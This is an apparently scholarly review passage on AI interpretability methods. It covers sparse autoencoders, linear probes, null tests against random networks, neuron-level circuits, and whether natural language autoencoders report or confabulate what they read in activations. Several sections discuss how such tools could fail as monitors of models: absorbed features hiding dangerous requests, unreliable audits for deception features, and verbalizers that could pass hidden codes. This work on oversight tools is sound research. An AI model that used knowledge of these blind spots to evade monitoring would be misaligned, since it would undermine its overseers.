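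Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both SAEs and linear probes are the wrong tools for activations in superposition. Their concern is with new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose that the features "French", "legal" and "sarcastic" point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and that every text has exactly two of them. A probe for French trains on texts that are French and legal, or legal and sarcastic. The only straight boundary that always separates these two groups amounts to checking whether

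French − sarcastic > 0

This is perfect on the training data. But when a text is both French and sarcastic, the probe gives the wrong answer whenever the sarcasm is stronger. The activation still contains the right answer, and a method that is given the three directions could recover it by finding which two add up to the activation.

They therefore propose solving a small optimization problem for each activation instead of relying on an SAE's encoder. This works almost perfectly on synthetic data with the true directions, even for new combinations of features, but not with the directions that SAEs learn, because many of those are substantially wrong. So the main obstacle seems to be learning good directions. On Pythia 70M, a very small language model, the per-activation method with better directions beat ordinary probes. On Gemma 2 2B it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, though TopK SAEs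 weren't the strongest baseline. The theory explains how linear probes could fail, but the probe for harmful intent had hardly any trouble with new jailbreaks.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench to test steering with SAEs from the same Gemma Scope collection. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They then filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the best 50 matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though prompting still did better.

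This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench averages suggest, and that the choice of features matters a lot. It is less clear that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen started from features that matched some available tag well, whereas an ordinary user starts with a concept and may find no good feature for it. They also took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might also have scored higher on them.

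These results weaken the conclusion reached in 2025 but don't overturn it. For a concept that someone can name and give examples of, a prompt or a probe is still the sensible first choice. Trained reader models also have a mixed record against simple tools, as the activation oracles' results on hidden traits and Chalnev's multiplication experiment showed.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Methods being compared should get the same labeled data, including any data used to choose a feature, a steering strength or the wording of a question. In AxBench, 144 labeled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a comparison that gives examples only to the probe mostly measures the value of the examples. Each AxBench example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, or under one cent for all 144. Labels are this cheap only for concepts that a language model can write examples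 of, which excludes, for instance, a model's secret plans.

Compute is harder to equalize, because an SAE or a reader model takes a lot of compute to train but can then be used for many questions, while each probe is trained for only one. An investigator with 10,000 questions can divide the training compute among them, but one with a single question should count all of it, unless someone else has already released a suitable SAE. Researchers' tuning effort matters too. More than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared when the attention-weighted baseline was included.

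Finally, the methods should have the same access to the subject model. A prompt works through an ordinary chat interface, but probes, SAEs and reader models need activations. Those activations should come from the same layers and tokens, and an SAE should preferably be trained on the model under study. For Gemma 2 2B, AxBench applied SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned version, because no others were available. Direct questions need the least access, but they depend on the model answering honestly. Tests on cooperative models may therefore overstate how useful direct questions would be on a model that conceals information.

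## Is the structure in the model or in the method?

K-means set to find 10,000 clusters returns 10,000 clusters, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 10,000 features returns 10,000 directions, whatever the activations look like. Getting them back therefore doesn't show that the model uses them. Supporters of unsupervised methods point to good labels, accurate reconstructions and successful steering as evidence that the structure is real. Critics reply that a method might do well on all three even when there is nothing to find. Several groups have tested this by trying the methods on untrained networks, on artificial data, and with SAEs that are partly random.

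### Running a method where there is nothing to find

A *null test* applies a method to data that lacks the structure in question. Suppose someone draws a million numbers from a bell curve, which has a single peak and no separate groups, and asks k-means for two clusters. K-means cuts the curve in the middle and puts a centre 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.64, and with four clusters it rises to 0.88. If the noise instead has 1,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, two clusters give an FVE below 0.001. But activations often vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise with the same uneven spread could still score well, so a fair null test should use noise that matches this spread.

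*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study. The researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They then ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. In a scan with 10,000 measuring points, about 500 will pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance.

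The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these weak correlations, but a linear probe on the random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random copies of itself:

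p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 6 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 7/101, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Probes on random networks can do well because these networks still give each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors reflects which words are in the review. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

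In the other two tests, training did make a measurable difference. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the random ones, but only in the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper kept Pythia 160M's learned word vectors and randomized everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Someone who only wants to read locations from the activations can use the probe whether or not trained layers beat random ones, but the claim that the model's layers compute something about location depends on that comparison.

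SAEs have the same problem. The paper cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Text has its own structure. For example, legal words tend to occur near other legal words. Random layers may preserve much of this structure, so a feature with a good label might reflect the text and tell us little about what the model has learned. Label scores can't distinguish features of the text from features the model has learned, because they measure only how well a description predicts when the feature is active.

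### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics would remove only some of these errors. The deeper problem is that many questions about networks are *non-identifiable*, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Its smallest example is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the output is still always right, so A seems to explain the behaviour. If the researcher switches A off instead, B seems to explain it. The two explanations are equally simple, so the researcher can't use simplicity to choose between them. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B can't predict. Only the explanation with both nodes correctly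 predicts the result of every such experiment.

SAEs and probes have a related problem, which the paper calls *underspecification*. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and the training method determines which one the researcher sees. The sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but the remaining dictionaries may still contain different features.

One could object that a network does implement one particular algorithm, whether or not current methods can find it. The paper doesn't deny this, but replies that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others, so non-identifiability matters even more to people who believe there is a single right answer.

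### Different features from the same activations

An easy way to look for this kind of disagreement is to train an SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features depended on the seed across several layers, three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

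The 30 per cent overlap between runs has at least two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the overlap alone which is right. Each run might find a different part of a larger stock of real features. If a run picked its 131,000 features at random from that stock, an overlap of 30 per cent would imply about 440,000 features in all, and bigger dictionaries should then overlap more. Or many of the directions might depend more on the dictionary's starting weights than on the model.

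In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that features are largely universal across models. Their main SAE was for a very small model and had only 4,096 features, so both results could be true if only common features recur.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two and then eleven as the SAEs grew. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* treats this as an advantage and calls the number of features a "knob" for resolution. In 2025, Leask and colleagues drew the more critical conclusion that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis. If the eleven features are parts of the one, or the one is a blend of the eleven, it's hard to say which of them the model uses.

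*Absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues have studied, is more troublesome because it makes a feature's label wrong in ways that are easy to miss. A specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Suppose a model represents every French word with the unit vector g, and adds a second unit vector s, at right angles to g, for the word "juge". Most French words then have the activation g, and "juge" has g + s.

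An SAE with one feature for French and one for "juge" can rebuild both activations perfectly, and the sparsity penalty on "juge" is 2λ. But suppose the second feature points along g + s instead. It can then rebuild "juge" alone, with a weight of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The French feature has to stay silent on "juge" for this to work, which the encoder can arrange by computing

French = g · h − s · h

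This gives 1 for other French words and 0 for "juge". The reconstruction is still perfect and the loss is lower, so training favors a French feature that responds to every French word except "juge". A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but it also benefits because it can use the freed place among its k active features for something else.

Someone who checked the feature on a few dozen French texts would probably label it "French" and miss the gap. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues described has a gap at "al-" that looks like absorption, though it could have another cause. A monitor for dangerous requests could similarly miss one kind of request if a more specific feature activated on it instead.

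### Scoring well with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how much we can infer about an SAE's features from good scores. Three of the four leading designs in the study reconstructed artificial data fairly well but found few of its true features. The researchers built each artificial activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 random directions from a set of 3,200. They gave every SAE the correct number of total and active features. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with some direction in the SAE was above 0.8.

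In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. Three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features. The ordinary TopK design found 99.9 per cent of them. In the other version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK then found 43 per cent of the features, and nearly all the features that any design found were among the most common.

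TopK's success in the first version shows that the features could be found, so the data doesn't explain why the other designs did worse. Stability across seeds is also a poor guide to correctness, because an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. TopK SAEs were the less stable ones in Paulo and Belrose's study but did best here, although the two settings are very different.

The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one way. It has 20 features active in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. In the same study's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs used one active feature for every 7 to 29 dimensions, which would leave less interference. But the artificial features appeared independently of one another, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make the task harder.

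*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* explains why a related score can be misleading in real models. Researchers often replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the model's loss on predicting text increases. An SAE that captured only half of the features, or even a tenth, might increase the loss by only a fraction of a unit. But the same increase matters more when the loss is low, because improvements become harder to get as the loss falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

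The second half of the study uses real activations, where nobody knows the true features. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding how strongly each feature responds, while the thresholds and the decoder's directions can change.
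- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction but must keep it at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The ordinary SAEs scored at most slightly higher than the frozen versions on the usual tests, though they should have scored much higher if those tests detected real features. On label accuracy, the soft-frozen version of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. When a probe could use only the best feature for each concept, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. The researchers suggest that size alone explains much of this, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

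They also ran a causal test, replacing some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checking whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the soft-frozen version did as well or better.

These results are a serious problem for the tests, but "random" is a rather strong word for the soft-frozen version. If a real feature is at right angles to a random starting direction, the SAE can turn that direction until its cosine with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the constraint. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The versions with fully frozen parts did worse on some tests, and the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 in the causal test. On reconstruction, a JumpReLU SAE (a design with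 a learned threshold for each feature) explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 79 per cent for its soft-frozen version and 58 per cent with a frozen decoder. So reconstruction and causal editing can at least partly distinguish learned directions from entirely random ones, which probing with a single feature could not do.

The researchers introduced the soft-frozen version because they noticed that an ordinary SAE's directions stay close to where they start, even after most of the improvement in reconstruction. If this is typical, it would help explain why different seeds give different features. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and say that clearly beating these baselines would be better evidence that a design finds real features.

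### Curves instead of directions

SAEs also assume that each unit of meaning is a direction, but the true structure might have another shape. For instance, a model could represent the time of day as a position on a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. An SAE that uses one feature at a time would need many features to cover the circle, each for a different range of times. With 12 evenly spaced features, a time halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each. Using one of them alone loses sin² 15°, or about 7 per cent, of the activation's squared length. With 24 features, the largest loss is less than 2 per cent.

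As the dictionary grew, the reconstruction would keep improving and features would keep splitting, even though the circle has no natural pieces. Training with another seed might put the boundaries between pieces elsewhere. A researcher could still label one piece "late afternoon", and the label would predict new activations well. The regions used by Shafran and colleagues could follow the circle more closely because each region has its own local directions, but the researcher would still choose how many regions to use.

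Curves like this would count against the strongest version of the superposition hypothesis. In a discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author defines a feature as a linear direction with a specific function in the model, and says that a mechanism that is hard to describe using such features would be evidence against the hypothesis. Supporters could define features more loosely, but then the hypothesis would predict less.

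### Going back to neurons

Neurons are a natural alternative if SAE features depend so much on training choices. A model's neurons are the same for every researcher, and finding them doesn't require training another network. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but two pieces of work from 2026 cast doubt on that.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". To evaluate a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured the model's remaining preference for the right verb:

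faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything averaged)

If the preference for "are" is 5 points in the full model, 1 in the averaged model and 4.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second test removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should make the preference disappear.

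Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output, W₂ · f(W₁ · x), whose individual coordinates have no special meaning, instead of the neuron activations, f(W₁ · x). Switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores. Arora and colleagues also studied a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps and could change the answer by steering them.

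This shows that SAEs aren't necessary for finding small circuits, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, Korean text and HTTP requests could belong to the agreement circuit, and its other meanings wouldn't matter on English sentences about parents and athletes.

Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, makes the stronger claim that most neurons have one main meaning. He helped establish the view he now rejects by co-writing the 2020 study of InceptionV1 and later starting OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he published his essay on the claim on 15 October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

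Cammarata has a new explanation of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables and foxes' faces, but not to a snail or a Dobermann's face. An older introduction, *What are polysemantic neurons*, argued that the things such neurons respond to have no common feature. It cited experiments in which researchers generated images that strongly activated the neurons and got only cats and cars, with no sign of a shared property such as sleekness. The V shape explains some of the examples better than that account did, but it is less obvious how it explains the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also reported.

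Cammarata describes a process in language models that he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains new meanings related to its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" and also to some web addresses in base64, which contained words with "pr" when he decoded them. Superposition would instead put unrelated meanings in the same neuron.

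A neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative values. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in 2023, and now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

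These figures aren't directly comparable, and thezvi makes the same point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent in *I Can See Everything*. Even for GPT-2 XL, both the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood have changed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and says several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that knowing what a neuron usually does can't guarantee a complete picture, because it may play a different role in combination with other neurons.

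The number of meanings a method finds in a neuron can depend on what it was designed to look for. *NeuronScope*, which is designed to separate meanings, breaks a neuron's possible meanings into small statements and clusters them. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an early stage of the method gave about five clusters per neuron. An audit that looked for one main job per neuron usually found one. Both could be describing the same neurons at different levels of detail.

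*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations as one possible control. In this case, that would mean auditing random mixtures of neurons with the same tools and standards. If capable language models could also find one main job for most of these mixtures, the 90 per cent would mostly reflect the models' skill at finding themes. If they couldn't, Cammarata would have strong evidence that neurons are special.

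### Better training and causal evidence

Supporters of SAEs can change how SAEs are trained. One proposed improvement, the *Matryoshka SAE*, trains nested dictionaries together. A small group of features has to rebuild the activation alone, as does a larger group that includes it, and so on. In the absorption example, suppose the smallest group contains the French feature but no feature for "juge". The group's squared error on "juge" is 2 if the French feature is inactive and 1 if it activates normally. This difference favors keeping the general feature active, and it can outweigh the lower sparsity penalty from absorption.

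Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that did badly on the artificial data. When some features were much more common than others, these SAEs found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. But the data was a poor test of what Matryoshka SAEs are designed for, because its features were independent and none was a special case of another.

Another reply is that features affect the model in ways their labels predict. For example, one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet add instead of multiply. Features from a trained SAE also did better than those from an SAE with random weights on the intervention score of Paulo and colleagues. Label scores based only on inputs can't provide this kind of evidence.

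Different methods also sometimes agree. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic researchers used features to study the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, and found that Claude represented "rabbit" at the line break, before writing the second line. An NLA, which doesn't rely on a dictionary of features, gave a similar explanation of the same line break in Claude Opus 4.6. This agreement is hard to explain as an accident of how SAEs work. But the NLA researchers chose the example because of the earlier finding, so their result is not a fully independent discovery.

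Causal tests need controls as well. In the Paris and Tokyo experiment, features constrained to stay near random directions worked as well as ordinary ones. The experiment used examples to learn which features to exchange, and with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some combination may work even if the features are poor. A test is more convincing when researchers choose a feature by its label before seeing its effects, then compare it with random directions of the same strength.

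### How much uniqueness matters

A description can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses. For example, an SAE trained from another seed might have divided base64 differently in the one-layer model, but researchers could still use new strings to confirm that the model distinguishes encoded text from other data.

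Other claims depend much more on having the right units. An auditor might say that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, or that a list of features covers everything that influenced its answer. When most of an SAE's features are missing from a second training run, neither claim is reliable. Training several SAEs and looking for features that recur would be a partial check, though it takes several times the compute and would still miss any feature that none of them learned.

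*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also defends choosing explanations for their usefulness, but warns that a test of usefulness can produce false discoveries unless it includes a null. When the evidence fits several explanations, it recommends reporting all of them. It exempts exploratory work, where researchers use a method only to get ideas to test later. For an SAE, that would mean researchers can look through features freely, but must use new data and suitable controls before saying what the model has learned.

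## Does a written explanation report the activation or guess at it?

Suppose a subject model is given "She flew to the capital of Germany", and a reader model describes the last activation as being about Berlin. The subject may have worked out the city, so that the activation contains Berlin and the reader reports it. Or the activation may contain only the phrase "capital of Germany", from which the reader works out the city itself. Or the reader may get almost nothing from the activation and name Berlin because the investigator's question mentioned Germany. The description is the same in all three cases, but it correctly describes what the subject computed only in the first.

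Recovering the input from an activation is called *text inversion*. This has limited use because investigators usually have the input already. They mostly want *privileged information*, facts about the subject's internal state that nobody could get from the input text alone. A reader that names Berlin without any basis in the activation is confabulating, even though it happens to be right.

### What the input text already gives away

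In the 2025 paper that introduced PersonaQA, Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether readers provide privileged information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarizes two of their findings: the existing benchmarks for reader models could be solved from the input text alone, and readers' answers often reflected their own knowledge instead of the subject model's. A good score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reader used anything from the activation that wasn't already in the text.

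One way to check whether a reader is guessing is to take the activation away. When Li, Guo and colleagues replaced the activations, the Qwen reader's accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. Another way is to use questions about invented people, as in PersonaQA, so that the reader can't rely on its own knowledge. Activation oracles recovered some of the facts about these people and some of the secret words in the Taboo test, none of which were in the prompt. This is decent evidence that readers can obtain privileged information, although they missed most of it.

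Questions can also encourage confabulation. To test whether a model had ethical reasons for its answer in an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues questioned one of their own oracles. The oracle invented an explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers found such errors harder to interpret than those of NLAs.

Denamganaï describes more generally where access to activations can help. The transcript settles some claims, such as "the user asks about trademarks", but may not settle others, such as "the model intends to refuse". A claim is settled if it is true of every computation consistent with what the monitor reads. Giving the monitor an activation as well as the transcript can only add to the settled claims, so it can outperform someone who reads the transcript alone only on the claims that were added. These are also the claims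 that researchers have the most trouble checking.

### A perfect score for false statements

NLAs avoid leading questions, but their training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. For example, a subject model might have only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about Berlin and (0, 1) for texts about Madrid. If the verbalizer describes the first as "a text about Paris" and the second as "a text about Rome", the reconstructor learns to turn "Paris" into (1, 0) and "Rome" into (0, 1).

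Every reconstruction is now exact. If the two activations are equally common, their mean is (0.5, 0.5) and their variance is 0.5, so

FVE = 1 − 0/0.5 = 1

Every statement the verbalizer makes is false, yet it gets an FVE of 1. A verbalizer that made true statements would get the same score, so the reconstruction reward doesn't favor true statements over false ones.

The penalty for moving away from the warm start does distinguish between them. Suppose that after the warm start, the verbalizer outputs "Berlin" for the Berlin activation with probability 0.9 and "Paris" with probability 0.01. If β is the weight of the penalty, always outputting "Berlin" would incur a penalty of about 0.1β, and always outputting "Paris" about 4.6β. But the penalty favors whichever answer the warm start made more likely, so it would favor the false answer if the warm start had trained the verbalizer to output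 "Paris".

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem goes beyond codes of this kind. They distinguish words that identify an activation from words that characterize what it does. In their example, an explanation lists words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The word "sorry" might be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If someone then replaced the rest with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

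They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their explanation was that it first represented Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

NLA researchers also steer models with edited explanations, as in the experiment where changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection between the activation and the answer. But the steering vector contains the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. The experiment doesn't establish that the original activation was a belief about rewards rather than, for example, a representation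 of the instructions.

The amount of correct information an explanation needs to identify an activation depends on the alternatives. Chalnev's success rate was 95.7 per cent, but choosing one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which the kind of document and the last word could easily supply. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

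Denamganaï therefore tried much closer alternatives, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and real chat conversations. The NLA's reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each candidate explanation c into a vector R(c), and the candidate's score was the cosine similarity between R(c) and the true activation h. The original explanation competed with up to eight others for each conversation:

- Against explanations of activations from other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons.
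- Against copies of itself in which another model had made one claim false, it won 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 47 to 73 per cent.

In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï used the explanations to pick the right activation out of 40, and succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time when a claim had been changed, compared with 95.0 per cent with the originals.

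The geometry helps explain this. The reconstruction from an original explanation was already about 22 degrees from the true activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough for a change this small, gives a new error of about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees, which matches the measured increase of 0.06 degrees for a false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so rewording affected the reconstruction far more than adding a falsehood did.

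The reconstructor may still respond slightly to changes in meaning, since the original explanation won only about half the time against versions with random word swaps. That response may also be stronger than cosine similarity shows. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output separated original explanations from superficially changed ones with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for cosine similarity, but Denamganaï hasn't tried it on the false claims. The test covers one NLA and 35 conversations. The altered claims were all about the input, such as whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright, which someone with the transcript could probably tell at once.

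Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing claims in a released Qwen2.5 7B NLA's explanations one at a time. A claim counted as *grounded* if changing it made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The explanations reconstructed well, scoring 0.84 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends much more on the general meaning than on individual facts.

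### Which statements tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations that could be checked against the input text, judge whether each was true, and sort them by specificity. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about named people and things or about details such as quotations. Other researchers who later trained their own NLAs give the shares of true claims as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named people and things, and 24 per cent for details.

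Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. An investigator could learn the text's general subject from this explanation but couldn't rely on the title.

The researchers also looked for ways to recognize true claims without checking the text. They ran the NLA on the last 10 tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so one that calls Berlin "Paris" would do so at every token.

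In another test, they deleted single claims from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened most when they deleted true claims, less when they deleted false claims related to the text, and least when they deleted unrelated false claims. The results were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that the pattern reflects how close a claim is to the activation, not whether it is true, because if truth were what mattered, related and unrelated false claims should have the same effect. But a related false claim often contains some truth, so the test can't easily separate truth from closeness. For instance, the invented source still conveys that the text is about Korean records.

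The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs were trained, although training might be expected to reduce it if true claims help reconstruction more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B, and used a language model to compare each claim with the source text. Unsupported or contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved, reaching 78 to 84 per cent. The figure for four NLAs that Anthropic released was 76 to 93 per cent.

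The same explanations were informative. Another language model, given only an explanation, could classify the source text correctly about 80 per cent of the time and pick the true continuation from ten options about 97 per cent of the time. In one case, the text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names. All three were wrong, but a reader could still tell that the sentence was about someone's real name.

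Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source text doesn't back it up. This could include a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next, so their figures may overstate how much of an explanation is wrong about the activation. The figures are still high enough to affect how we interpret Denamganaï's test, which relied on the original explanation being true. If a claim in the NLA's explanation was already wrong, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over another false claim. Such cases may partly explain the near-chance result.

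### How much the warm start matters

Researchers tested how much Claude's warm-start summaries determine what the verbalizer later claims by training NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B from different summaries. Denamganaï also discusses this experiment.

In one version, every summary included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all the explanations within 100 steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, and by the end of training only 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage. The verbalizer had 150 tokens per explanation, so words that didn't help reconstruction left less room for words that did.

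The result was very different when the false content could help reconstruction. The researchers asked Claude to write only false statements about each text and used these for the warm start. The resulting NLA began with an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary one, but reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap:

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
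| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" if Claude judged it true of the source text. Although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, the NLA with the false warm start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. Training also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible.

This resembles the Paris and Rome example, but the explanations weren't entirely wrong. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the part of each summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so a correct quotation inside a false claim could account for much of the FVE. The results come from one small model and a small training set, but they show that an NLA can reach a good FVE with claims that are almost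 entirely false.

### Testing for hidden codes

A verbalizer could also convey information through features that a human reader would ignore, such as the order of its points or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanations or removing contradictions reduced FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

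Denamganaï found a similar result with the Qwen NLA. Paraphrases by a model that hadn't been trained with the NLA typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting another conversation's explanation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent as far, so the reconstructor relies on word order, as reading English requires. But about 5 per cent of the paraphrases seriously damaged the reconstruction, and their wording didn't show why.

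These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on meaning. If the reconstructor has learned that any mention of Paris stands for Berlin, it will also treat "the French capital" and "la capitale de la France" as Berlin, so FVE will stay high even though the explanation is false.

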